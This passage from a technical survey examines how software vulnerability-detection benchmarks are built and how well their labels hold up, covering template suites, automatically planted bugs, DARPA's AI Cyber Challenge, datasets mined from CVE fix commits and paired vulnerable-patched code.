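That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because many of the harmless cases are decoys that look like command injections. Most harmless code in a real project doesn't, so an analyser should flag a smaller share of it. Neither precision nor the false positive rate can be carried over to a real project, because the high base rate inflates the first and the decoys inflate the second.

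### Language models and leaked answers

Both suites have been public for a decade or more. OWASP publishes a spreadsheet with the correct answer to every test in the same repository as the code. The Hugging Face copy of Juliet puts the good and bad versions of each case in neighbouring columns. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) argues that language models have probably trained on both suites, so a high score may reflect memorization. The paper doesn't measure memorization for either suite, and the leakage figures it cites come from other software benchmarks.

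Lu and colleagues come closest to testing this on Juliet. They removed the hints from 100 programs, then rewrote the code without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. A model got credit for spotting a flaw only if it also gave the right cause. Across ten models, the average F1 on this stricter measure fell by 26.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69 to 23. When the prompt named the weakness to look for, the average drop was 14.5 points.

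Models that had memorized the original files would show such a drop. Models that had never seen Juliet would also show it if they relied on familiar variable names or analyzed the padded code less accurately. The experiment shows that small changes in wording greatly affect performance, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The two small models in the table did little better than chance on the OWASP Benchmark, so they evidently hadn't memorised the answers. Larger models do much better at the easier task of identifying false alerts from a static analyser. *ZeroFalse* tested ten models on this task with CodeQL's alerts. Grok 4 reached an F1 of 0.912 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.910.

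The models ranked differently on 58 alerts from seven real Java projects. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 0.955. Gemini recognised only 8 of the 35 false alarms, and its F1 fell to 0.372. Memorising OWASP's answers might explain that drop, but Grok 4 scored 0.923, slightly higher than on the suite. The comparison is weak evidence for or against memorisation because there were so few alerts and the fixes for the real projects are also public.

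Xiong and Zhang provide better evidence. The four analysers together flagged 98.3% of OWASP's harmless cases, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cut that to 6.3%. The false positive rate doesn't show how many real vulnerabilities the agent dismissed. The researchers had switched off web browsing so that agents couldn't look up the answers. When they switched it on for 50 cases with a different agent, that agent recognised 41 false alarms, compared with 43 without browsing.

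The agent also recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms from C and C++ projects. The model can't have trained on those answers, because the vulnerabilities in the projects were fixed 10 to 12 months after its training cutoff and the researchers labelled the alerts themselves. The agent's success on the OWASP Benchmark is therefore probably due in good part to real ability, though this is little evidence about other models.

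### The case for templates

The strongest reason to keep these suites is that the right answer is known in advance. That answer still depends on how vulnerability is defined, as the disputes over OWASP's cases show. A mistake in a template also spreads to every case made from it, though it is easier to correct than thousands of separate labelling errors. NIST lists seven weakness categories that the NSA removed from Juliet's C and C++ part as invalid. Separately, a database error put wrong files into some cases in NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support* until NIST fixed it in November 2018.

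Templates can also cover weaknesses that are rare in real code, as long as a short program can contain them. A team can use 864 Juliet cases to test whether its analyser detects division by zero, even if its own software has never had that bug.

Most flaws in Juliet have a harmless counterpart, so OpenSSF's objection that synthetic code measures false positives poorly because it lacks repaired versions doesn't apply to most of the suite. OpenSSF also objects that volunteers can't keep such suites up to date with current frameworks. This is harder to answer, because Juliet's C code follows the 1989 version of the language and uses no third-party libraries.

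Templates also let a tester change one thing at a time. If a tool finds the CWE-126 flaw in variant 01 but misses the same flaw in variant 53, the reason must be variant 53's path through four files. Lu and colleagues chose Juliet for their rewording experiment partly because they could compile each altered program and check by hand that the flaw was still there. Real vulnerabilities often depend on code in many places, so automatic rewording might have changed the flaw itself. For someone improving a tool, a miss on one variant is more useful than the total score because it shows what the tool can't yet follow.

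## Bugs planted in real programs, compared with natural ones

Planting a bug in an existing program keeps the main advantage of a template suite, a known answer, and replaces the toy code with real code. But the planted bug may look nothing like one a programmer would make by accident. Researchers can check this by testing the same tools on planted and natural bugs in the same programs.

### How the bugs get in

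LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), the best-known tool for planting bugs, dates from 2016 and works on C programs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) explains that LAVA runs the program on a sample input and tracks what happens to each byte. It picks bytes that can change without altering what the program does, then adds code that saves them and, later in the same run, corrupts memory only if they have one particular value. It then tests the altered program to check that this value triggers the bug and that ordinary inputs don't cause a crash.

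In Larkspur, the hypothetical image library, the spare bytes could come from an image's comment field. A simplified version would look like this:

```c
lava_set(7, comment_bytes);         // input bytes that nothing else uses
/* ... later, in the function that copies a row ... */
if (lava_get(7) == 0x3fa94c21)      // an arbitrary value
    dest += lava_get(7);            // move the copy out of bounds
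memcpy(dest, row, length);
```

Planted bugs are usually used to test fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. The standard test set is LAVA-M, four small Unix utilities with 28, 44, 57 and 2,265 planted bugs, according to *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018). Each bug is triggered by a particular four-byte value. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) points out that LAVA, the tool that plants the bugs, can plant only buffer overflows. LAVA's creators never claimed the bugs were very realistic, and wrote in a passage quoted in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) that much of their future work would go into making them more like those in real programs.

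Later tools model their bugs on real flaws. VulGen uses a neural network to choose where to plant a bug, then applies an edit pattern that its developers extracted from past fixes. VGX also learns where to plant bugs, and adds patterns based on human knowledge of vulnerabilities. Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) note in *GraftyVul* that both tools produce only labelled code, without checking that anyone can trigger the flaw. LAVA's bugs are cruder, but each comes with an input that triggers it.

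Language models can also plant bugs. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 GitHub files in each of four programming languages. They prompted Qwen2.5-32B to identify which of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list each file could plausibly contain. They then had the same model rewrite the file to include one, three, five or nine of those weaknesses, with instructions to be subtle and leave no comments that would reveal them. They tested five models on listing the weaknesses in each rewritten file. The strongest overall, Llama 3.3 70B, found 94% of the planted flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 46% in C files with nine.

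Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models tend to stop after finding a few problems. That may be right, but the model that planted the flaws may also have left out some of the nine. The paper doesn't describe compiling the rewritten files or confirming that each flaw is present, and a flaw that was never added would count as a miss.

They acknowledge two other weaknesses. A sudden change of style may reveal which code was rewritten. They also assumed that the original files had no flaws, so a correct report of an older bug counts as a false positive. Yet precision is at least 99% in nearly every test, so the models almost never named a weakness that wasn't on the list of planted ones, which is surprising for ordinary GitHub code. One model's Python results also match its C results to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

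### Fuzzers on both kinds of bug

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the planted bugs in a set of C utilities and 60% of the CVEs in a set of web frameworks. Planted bugs could be easier to find, but the gap could also come from the language, the length of the files or mistakes in the labels. Comparing planted and natural bugs in the same program rules out language, size and coding style as explanations.

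Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. Sixteen of the targets came from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition whose organisers planted most bugs with newer versions of LAVA. Three of those sixteen were slightly outdated copies of the database SQLite, the network tool tcpdump and the file-type identifier `file`. These three contained 204 planted bugs and at least 50 natural ones that people had already reported publicly. The fuzzers found 155 of the planted bugs and none of the natural ones.

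The test setup partly explains why the fuzzers found none of the natural bugs. Most of these bugs corrupt memory without an obvious crash, and the researchers had not turned on the memory checker that would have exposed them. LAVA's bugs crash even without the checker. The 17 natural bugs that the researchers examined in tcpdump all need command-line options that the competition didn't use, so no input could have reached them. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in `file`.

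The position of the bugs is better evidence. Bundt and colleagues mapped the code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour, then counted the steps from there to each bug. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one step away. In `file`, all the planted bugs were that close, while the two natural bugs that needed no memory checker were at least two functions further on. In SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the code blocks that the inputs for the natural bugs pass through. The difference arises because LAVA plants bugs along the path of a sample input, and fuzzers also start from sample inputs.

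However, these natural bugs are probably harder to find than average. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing `file` for years, so the easy ones were already gone. If nobody had ever fuzzed Larkspur, its missing width check might be as easy to find as any bug LAVA would plant.

How hard a planted bug is to find also depends on whether the tool has access to the values that trigger it. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs when it had to guess those values. It found 655 when given a list of constants copied from the compiled program, because LAVA's trigger values are among those constants. Natural bugs seldom depend so directly on one fixed number, so such a list should help much less in finding them.

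This may be why descriptions of LAVA-M differ so much. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* calls its bugs "highly complex", while *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites later work in which modern fuzzers have "solved" them. Newer versions of LAVA can make the trigger an equation in three values from the input. Several fuzzers turned the equation back into a simple comparison by setting two of the values to 0 or 1. A language model that reads the source code might not need to do that, since it could search for calls to `lava_get`.

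Bundt and colleagues still want to keep planted bugs, because natural bugs with a known cause and triggering input are scarce. They recommend planting bugs farther from commonly executed code, with triggers that depend on more complicated calculations.

### Twelve models and 42 hardware designs

Most AI detectors read a program rather than running it as fuzzers do, and the closest comparison for them comes from hardware. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models a specification and a circuit design written in Verilog, and asked each model to judge whether the design met the specification without running it.

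For each of 42 specifications, Mahmud had a correct design, one with a natural bug and one with a planted bug. Each design with a planted bug was a mutant, a copy of the correct design with a single small change such as a flipped comparison. Simulation confirmed that the correct designs passed their tests and both kinds of buggy design failed. The models saw one design at a time. Their pooled results were as follows.

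| | With natural bugs | With mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy designs that models accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct designs that models rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models found 94.4% of the natural bugs and 98.2% of the planted ones, so they missed natural bugs about three times as often. The false positive rate barely changed, as expected, because both rounds used the same correct designs. Planting bugs changes only the buggy half of such a test, so it can't affect how realistic the false positive rate is.

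Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for nine of the 28 misses on natural bugs and four of the nine on mutants. Without it, the totals are 19 and five out of 462, so the difference doesn't depend on one bad model. The size of the difference is much less certain, because Mahmud's significance test treats the 504 judgements as independent. They concern only 42 designs, and one deceptive design can mislead several models. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for the number of tests.

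Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug is in code that a model generated to look right. Detection also depends on the type of mutant. On a larger set of 50 mutants, the twelve models had ten misses, six of them on mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression.

These are functional bugs, not security findings. The circuit does the wrong thing, but nobody has shown that an attacker could benefit. All the natural bugs in the 42-design comparison also come from language models' failed attempts to write the design, so they are natural only in the sense that nobody planted them. Human mistakes, such as a forgotten bounds check in C, may leave different traces in the code.

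Natural bugs also need more careful checking. In a larger collection of 120 designs, Mahmud found six "buggy" designs whose logic was correct but which had failed because of simulation quirks. Mahmud removed them before making the comparison. They had produced 59 of the models' 118 apparent misses, so keeping them would have doubled the number of apparent misses.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered complete systems, which spent about 143 hours searching real open-source C and Java programs for flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers made most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on old vulnerabilities, so that the answers wouldn't be in the models' training data. A few were natural flaws the organisers came across while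 preparing the challenges.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. Zhang and colleagues later used the competition's records to count natural flaws and found more than the official results list.

| | Planted flaws | Natural flaws, DARPA's count | Natural flaws, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 63 | unknown | unknown |
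| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 | 25 |
| Patched | 43 (68%) | 11 | 12 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts have lower percentages. The 86% is a combined result for the seven systems, counting a flaw as found if any of them found it. DARPA (2024) reported that systems in the 2024 semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one natural bug in SQLite.

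The unknowns in the first row prevent the most useful comparison, between the systems' recall on planted flaws and their recall on natural ones. Nobody knows how many natural flaws the programs contained, so the 25 found could be most of them or a small fraction.

As a rough comparison, teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found and, by the later count, 48% of the natural ones. Natural flaws may well be harder to repair, but the mix of languages also differed. Forty of the 63 planted flaws were in C, while 12 of the 18 natural flaws in DARPA's count were in Java. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows 11 patches for natural flaws in Java programs and none for the six in C.

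The organisers also made some of the planted flaws easy on purpose. According to their notes, most of those in three of the C programs were there to test patching and whether tools could recognise duplicates, so they didn't need to be hard to find. Some others were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions, and deleting the marked code repaired them. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer under good conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

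Two-thirds of the scored challenges also told the systems which recent code change to examine. Where the organisers had planted a flaw, the change was 163 to 1,407 lines long. Eight of these challenges had no planted flaw, so any flaw would have to be natural, and their changes ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million. A system looking for a planted flaw therefore had much less code to search.

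The planted flaws still tested more than fuzzing. The systems found 22 that the ordinary fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models' ability to work out what kind of input the code would accept. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that pointed to a code change. Every team also found at least one natural flaw, so the systems' abilities extended beyond planted bugs.

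### What a shared program doesn't control

Planted and natural bugs in the same program can differ in more than their origin. Mahmud's mutants are smaller changes than many natural bugs, and LAVA's bugs are closer to the code that fuzzers reach first. To measure the effect of planting alone, a researcher would have to match planted and natural bugs by type, size and depth, which none of these studies did. A planted bug that matched a natural one in all three might be just as hard to find.

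Evidence on whether people plant better bugs than LAVA does is mixed. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* found that the flaws specialists wrote for an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, resembled real ones in most of the features it measured. But a bug can look realistic and still be easy to reach. Bundt and colleagues found that fuzzers needed about as long to find hand-planted bugs as LAVA's newer ones, though they had only a few hand-planted bugs to test.

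The natural bugs in these comparisons are also a selected sample, because a bug must already have been found to serve as a known answer. Bundt and colleagues warn that this may favour tools similar to the ones that found the bugs. Academic fuzzers had found the natural bugs in both SQLite and `file`.

Fuzzers also detect a bug only if it has a visible effect when the program runs, usually a crash. Proving a flaw in the Cyber Challenge similarly required an input that made the program behave abnormally. A missing permission check can let a web shop's customer see someone else's invoice without causing a crash. None of these experiments compares planted and natural versions of this kind of flaw, although it is prominent in security teams' records.

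The answer key for bugs planted in a real program is also likely to be incomplete, because the surrounding code has natural bugs of its own. An automatic scorer using only the Cyber Challenge organisers' list would have marked all 25 natural flaws in the later count as false positives.

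## Datasets mined from CVE fixes

Public records list thousands of naturally occurring flaws together with their fixes, so dataset builders don't have to find each flaw themselves. A program can follow the links from CVE records to fix commits and turn each commit into labelled examples, producing much larger datasets than people could label by hand. The main weakness of this method is that fix commits often include changes unrelated to the flaw.

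### From a CVE record to a labelled function

Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul follow nearly the same recipe, which Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, describe in detail:

1. Collect published vulnerabilities. Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul start from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's catalogue of CVE records. DiverseVul starts from the security company Snyk's website and Red Hat's bug tracker.
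2. Follow the links in each record to the fix commit, and extract the functions in the files it touched.
3. Mark the old version of every changed function as vulnerable.
4. Mark the new versions as harmless, along with all the functions in those files that the commit left alone.

DiverseVul contains 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits in 797 C and C++ projects. Discussions on the two websites used to find these commits sometimes link to the commit that introduced a flaw instead of the one that fixed it. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded links whose surrounding text included words such as "introduced", and manually reviewed every commit that changed ten or more functions.

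Devign added human review. It searched four projects for commits whose messages contained security-related keywords, and three security researchers then voted on whether each commit fixed a vulnerability. The work took about 600 hours, and the released dataset covers two of the projects, FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. Its harmless functions come from commits judged unrelated to vulnerabilities. About 46% of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 6% in Big-Vul. The dataset doesn't record the type of flaw. Of the 87 works in the survey by Ristea and colleagues, 27 use Devign, more than any other dataset, and 17 use Big-Vul.

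However, the three researchers voted on commits, not functions. Every function changed by an approved commit counted as vulnerable, as in the automatic datasets.

### Commits that do more than fix the flaw

Suppose the commit that adds the missing width check to Larkspur's row-copying function also replaces a bare number with a named constant in four other functions. The recipe marks the old versions of all five as vulnerable, so four of the five labels are wrong. Under these labels, a detector that correctly flags only the row-copying function has a recall of 20% and an F1 of 0.33, while one that flags all five gets a perfect score.

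Real commits that fix vulnerabilities often include other changes. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ThingsBoard commit that fixed cross-site scripting flaws. According to its message, the commit also corrected a licence, added a test and removed unneeded imports.

Li and colleagues sorted 136 changes that a dataset would have counted as vulnerability fixes but that weren't:

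| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests | 56 |
| Ordinary bug fixes and new features | 52 |
| Supporting changes, such as adapting to a new library version | 20 |
| Restructuring of code | 7 |
| Documentation | 1 |

Many of the ordinary bug fixes were in the data because a keyword search had picked the wrong commit. For example, the search matched the word "attack" in a commit to a computer game about whether players could attack peaceful towns.

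### What the hand audits found

Several groups have measured label accuracy, the share of functions labelled vulnerable that really are. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, randomly sampled 70 of these functions from each dataset. Two of them separately read the commit, the function and any vulnerability report, and the team then discussed any disagreements. They accepted a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability or if the case was ambiguous.

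Chen and colleagues were stricter, accepting a label only if the flaw was entirely within the labeled function. They checked 50 functions from DiverseVul and another 50 from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. Their percentages for those three datasets are consistent with samples of only 32, 29 and 23 functions, which add up to more than 50 because the datasets overlap.

Ding and colleagues applied the same strict test to 50 functions per dataset, in most cases with three reviewers and a majority vote. They audited Devign and the hand-labelled SVEN themselves, and took the figures for the four automatically labelled datasets from Chen and colleagues. Ristea and colleagues also report an audit by Risse and Böhme.

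| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and Böhme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54.3% | 25% | – | 39% |
| CVEfixes | – | 51.7% | – | – |
| CrossVul | – | 47.8% | – | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 50% |
| SVEN | – | – | 94% | – |

These samples are small. With 32 functions, the 25% for Big-Vul has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 42%. The intervals for CVEfixes (34% to 69%) and DiverseVul (46% to 72%) overlap so much that the audit can't show which dataset has better labels.

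The two lowest figures in the table are far below what Croft and colleagues found for the same datasets. For Big-Vul, the stricter definition could explain nearly all of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' sample, another 16% of the functions were part of a flaw spanning several functions, and 9% had changed only to support the fix. Counting both groups as correct would raise Big-Vul to 50%, close to Croft's 54.3%.

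The same adjustment doesn't close the gap for Devign. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap largely to their stricter criteria, but only 18% of their Devign sample belonged to flaws spanning several functions. Counting those would raise label accuracy from 24% to 42%, about half of Croft's 80% for the same dataset. The remaining 58% had nothing to do with security, mostly because they came from commits that didn't either. One such commit removed old code for detecting memory leaks. So the two groups must also have disagreed about which commits fix a vulnerability, even though both had security experience.

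The causes of wrong labels also differ between the two datasets. Croft and colleagues traced nearly half of Big-Vul's wrong labels to CVEs linked to the wrong commits, mainly in the browser project Chromium, which supplies 36% of the dataset's vulnerable functions. In Devign, the largest group came from irrelevant changes such as restructuring. Better links from CVEs to commits would correct many of Big-Vul's labels, but wouldn't help when a commit mixes a fix with unrelated cleanup.

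All of these audits checked only the functions labelled vulnerable. A harmless label usually means that nobody had reported a flaw in the function when the researchers collected it. If someone reports one later, the same code can enter the dataset again with the opposite label. Only about 0.1% of Big-Vul's functions have a copy with the opposite label, but that figure leaves out flaws that nobody has found. Croft and colleagues cite their own earlier research on another dataset, in which hidden flaws outnumbered known ones by at least two to one.

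### Copies and later code

Researchers usually split a dataset at random to train and test a detector on it. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the CVEfixes test set also appear in its training set, ignoring differences in spacing. The share was 12.7% for Big-Vul, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for Devign. Some copies arise because two commits fix the same CVE. A model can classify a copied function by memorizing it, which wouldn't help with new code.

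Random splits also let a model train on later code and then be tested on earlier code, which Ding and colleagues call "time travel". A security team checking current code has no access to future fixes. Suppose Larkspur's maintainers fix the missing width check in six functions in a single 2024 commit. A random split might put four of those functions in the training set and two in the test set, so the model has already seen the same mistake in the same project. It may also train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable one.

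Near-copies are even more common. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, measured them in their dataset VulSpot, which covers CVEs up to October 2026. When they split its C and C++ functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-copy in the training set. Keeping all the functions from one commit together reduced this to 16%. The 57% overstates how many functions a model could label correctly by copying the label of the closest match, because that match is often the function's own repaired version, which has the opposite label.

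The effect of near-copies on scores varies widely. Croft and colleagues trained the LineVul detector with and without near-copies that had the same label, and measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

| Dataset | With near-copies | Without near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 0.284 | 0.244 |
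| D2A | 0.774 | 0.141 |

D2A takes its labels from static analyser warnings that disappear after a bug fix, and 98% of its functions have a near-copy with the same label. Removing those copies reduced LineVul's recall on D2A from 63% to 5%. Removing near-copies from Big-Vul made no difference, so a high duplication rate alone doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

The clearest case of inflated scores comes from vulnerability repair, a task related to detection. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) re-examined a repair dataset that earlier researchers had made by merging Big-Vul and CVEfixes. Because the two datasets contain many of the same flaws, about half of the distinct test examples also appeared in the training set. VulRepair, a model trained on the merged dataset, had reportedly produced exactly the developers' repair in 44% of cases. Yadav and Wilson got 40% when they repeated the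 experiment. The figure fell to 9% when they removed the shared examples from the training set, and to 13% when they removed them from the test set instead.

This drop probably overstates how much copies affect detectors' scores. A repair counts only if it exactly matches the developers' version, which a model can easily reproduce from memory but is unlikely to write independently. A detector only has to answer yes or no, so it can be right by guessing.

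Removing copies also leaves the other errors in place. Yadav and Wilson checked 68 of the remaining test examples by hand, covering eight types of weakness. The label was wrong in 56% of them, often because the stated weakness didn't match the code, and 44% lacked code needed to understand the flaw or its fix. Only 31% had neither problem. The ACM, a professional society for computing, had given the dataset a badge that requires an independent audit.

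### PrimeVul's two rules

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix these problems without labelling everything by hand. They merged the commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul and removed copies. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then labelled a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two rules:

- **One function:** it is the only function that the fix commit changed.
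- **NVD description:** the vulnerability's description in the NVD names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

Larkspur's commit fails PrimeVul's first rule because it changed five functions. If the NVD description names the row-copying function, PrimeVul labels only that function as vulnerable under the second rule. If the description mentions only a crash caused by "a crafted image", PrimeVul drops the whole commit, including the real flaw.

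In samples of 50 labels from each rule, 86% were correct for the first and 92% for the second. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, so about 3% are vulnerable. The oldest 80% of the examples are for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from the same commit are kept in the same split. PrimeVul also includes a separate test on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions.

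The rules also discard many real flaws. If 60% of DiverseVul's labels are correct, it contains about 11,400 vulnerable functions. PrimeVul contains at most about 6,400, even though it drew on DiverseVul and three other sources. Most of the remaining flaws could be fixed by changing one function or had a description that named the right place. A flaw that requires matching changes to a lock in three functions, for example, is unlikely to be included.

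Ouchebara and Dupont point out that PrimeVul removes only exact copies, so near-copies can still end up in both the training and test sets, even though the data is split by date.

### CleanVul and VulSpot

Li and colleagues use a language model to decide which changes in a commit belong to the fix. The model reads the changed function with the commit message and other context, and simple rules then filter out unrelated changes. The method doesn't need an NVD description, so it also works for the many fix commits on GitHub that have no NVD entry. They searched 127,063 repositories, and the resulting dataset, CleanVul, has 8,198 functions in six languages. In their checks, label accuracy was 90.6%, up from 28.7% before filtering.

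That is close to PrimeVul's accuracy, but CleanVul selects fixes differently, keeping those that a language model recognises as security fixes. If those flaws are also easier for similar models to detect, those models will score higher on CleanVul than on a random sample of flaws. Li and colleagues' experiments don't test for this.

Ouchebara and Dupont grade labels by reliability instead of making a single cut. Each vulnerable function in VulSpot has one of three confidence tiers:

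| Tier | Rule | Share in C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| High | The only function changed, or named in the CVE description | 81% |
| Medium | The only function changed in its file, in a commit that changed several files | 17% |
| Low | One of several changed in its file, and named in the commit message | 3% |

Users can choose between a smaller, cleaner test and a larger, noisier one. The high tier's rules closely resemble PrimeVul's, so its accuracy may well be similar, but Ouchebara and Dupont haven't yet audited any of the tiers by hand. VulSpot never labels the other functions in an untidy commit as vulnerable, so it also misses some real flaws.

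VulSpot also records where each harmless function came from. In the C and C++ part, 93% are functions that the fix didn't touch and 6% are repaired versions. The rest are functions that the fix added (0.4%) and repaired functions that later needed another security fix (0.6%). A repaired function typically differs from its vulnerable version by two statements, whereas an untouched one may do something completely different. A detector could therefore flag most repaired functions and still have a low false positive rate on the full dataset, because repaired functions make up so little of it.

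The vulnerable line is harder to identify when the fix only adds code. Larkspur's fix only inserts a check, so a dataset that marks deleted or altered lines would not mark any line in it. This method would fail to locate the vulnerability in 27% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions. Ouchebara and Dupont link the new code to the existing statement it protects, such as Larkspur's copy operation, and can locate the vulnerability in 99.3% of those cases.

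Planned monthly updates to VulSpot would let researchers test a model on flaws published after its training. But adding recent CVEs also tilts the dataset toward Linux. The Linux kernel project has issued its own CVE numbers since February 2024, thousands a year, and the kernel now supplies 75% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions. An overall score on the C and C++ data therefore mostly measures how well a model does on Linux code. To address this, VulSpot offers a version that limits recent kernel CVEs, which lowers the kernel's share to 30%, and a test set without Linux.

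### How the errors affect scores

Duplicate functions tend to raise a detector's score, but wrong labels can raise or lower it. If only 54.3% of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels are correct, as in Croft and colleagues' audit, a detector that flagged every real flaw and nothing else would have a recall of about 54%. LineVul's recall on Big-Vul was 76%, with a precision of 92%. Its recall was higher than a perfect detector's would be, so it must have flagged many harmless functions mislabeled as vulnerable. It had evidently learned to predict something about how Big-Vul was built, perhaps which functions developers tend to change in a fix commit. Removing duplicates left the score unchanged, so they don't explain the result.

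Another experiment by Croft and colleagues supports this reading. They ran LineVul on the functions they had audited, all of which the datasets label as vulnerable, so its precision started at 100%. With corrected labels, precision fell to 71% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 20% on D2A, below the share of real flaws in each sample (80%, 54% and 29%). LineVul was therefore no better than chance at separating the real flaws from the mislabelled functions.

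The same wrong labels would lower the score of a detector that could recognise flaws, as in the Larkspur example. Wrong labels can therefore make one tool score below its actual skill and raise another tool's score for a skill nobody needs.

Strict labelling rules introduce their own bias. They favour flaws that developers fixed in one function, which may be easier to recognise from that function alone. But PrimeVul also has fewer vulnerable functions and no exact copies, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Moving from Big-Vul to PrimeVul combines all these changes, and it lowered the F1 of StarCoder2, a language model for code, from 68% to 3%. No fixed adjustment could convert a score on one mined dataset into a score on another, or into an estimate for a security team's own code.

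### What never gets in

Even with perfect labels, these datasets would cover only a small part of what security teams find. Of the 404,454 CVE records that Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded, 30,773 (7.6%) led to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's own site, and further filtering left 24,257 CVEs in VulSpot. They followed only links tagged as patches, so they may have missed some public fixes. But many CVEs concern commercial products whose source code isn't public.

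Datasets that start from CVE records leave out flaws without a CVE, including those fixed without an announcement ("silent" fixes) and nearly all flaws in a company's internal software. CleanVul can catch some silent fixes if the code is public and the commit message gives enough of a hint, but it would probably miss a fix with a message such as "clean up row handling".

Datasets mined from CVE fixes lack configuration faults because these faults have no vulnerable function to extract. If an administrator leaves a storage folder open to the public, for example, the fix is to change a setting. Yet security misconfiguration is second on OWASP's list of risks to web applications.

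The choice of languages further narrows the mix of weakness types. Chen and colleagues merged DiverseVul with five earlier datasets, using only C and C++ code, and listed how often each weakness type occurs in their training data. The first four types in this table are the top four on MITRE's 2025 list, and the last is fifth.

| Weakness | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.47% |
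| SQL injection | 0.31% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 0.10% |
| Missing authorization | 0.26% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 15.57% |

One test set had 311 functions with an out-of-bounds write, six with missing authorization and one with cross-site request forgery. A detector could miss all seven functions in the last two categories and its overall score would barely change.

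## Paired vulnerable and patched code

A detector can do well on a mined dataset by learning which kinds of functions tend to need security fixes, such as those that copy memory. Vulnerable-patched pairs remove that shortcut. The model sees Larkspur's row-copying function without the width check and, in a separate question, the same function with the check. It gets the pair right only if it calls the first version vulnerable and the second harmless.

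Ding and colleagues point out that many security fixes are tiny, such as a larger buffer, a different data type or one added check. A model that relies on the code's general appearance will label the vulnerable and patched versions the same.

### How researchers choose the pairs

The SVEN dataset contains 803 vulnerable functions paired with their fixes, 417 in C or C++ and 386 in Python, selected by hand from noisier datasets such as Big-Vul and CrossVul. It covers only nine kinds of weakness.

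VulnPatchPairs takes its pairs from Devign without further checking, so it includes Devign's wrong labels. Ding and colleagues audited VulnPatchPairs and found that only 36% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. In most of the other pairs, a perfect detector would classify both versions as harmless and be marked wrong, so it would score only about 36%.

PrimeVul matches each vulnerable function with its repaired version and keeps the pair if the two share at least 80% of their text. This excludes functions that the fix deleted or largely rewrote. The result is 5,480 pairs, of which the newest 564 are for testing. Later papers mostly use a version with 435 test pairs, listed for example in *Reva* (2026), so their percentages come from a slightly different test than the original ones.

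Pairs can also serve as training data. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions of a function and marks the blocks of the vulnerable one that the fix changed, so the model can learn where a flaw begins as well as whether there is one.

### Four outcomes and the value of guessing

A model can judge a pair in four ways. It can get both versions right, call both vulnerable, call both harmless, or get both wrong by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one.

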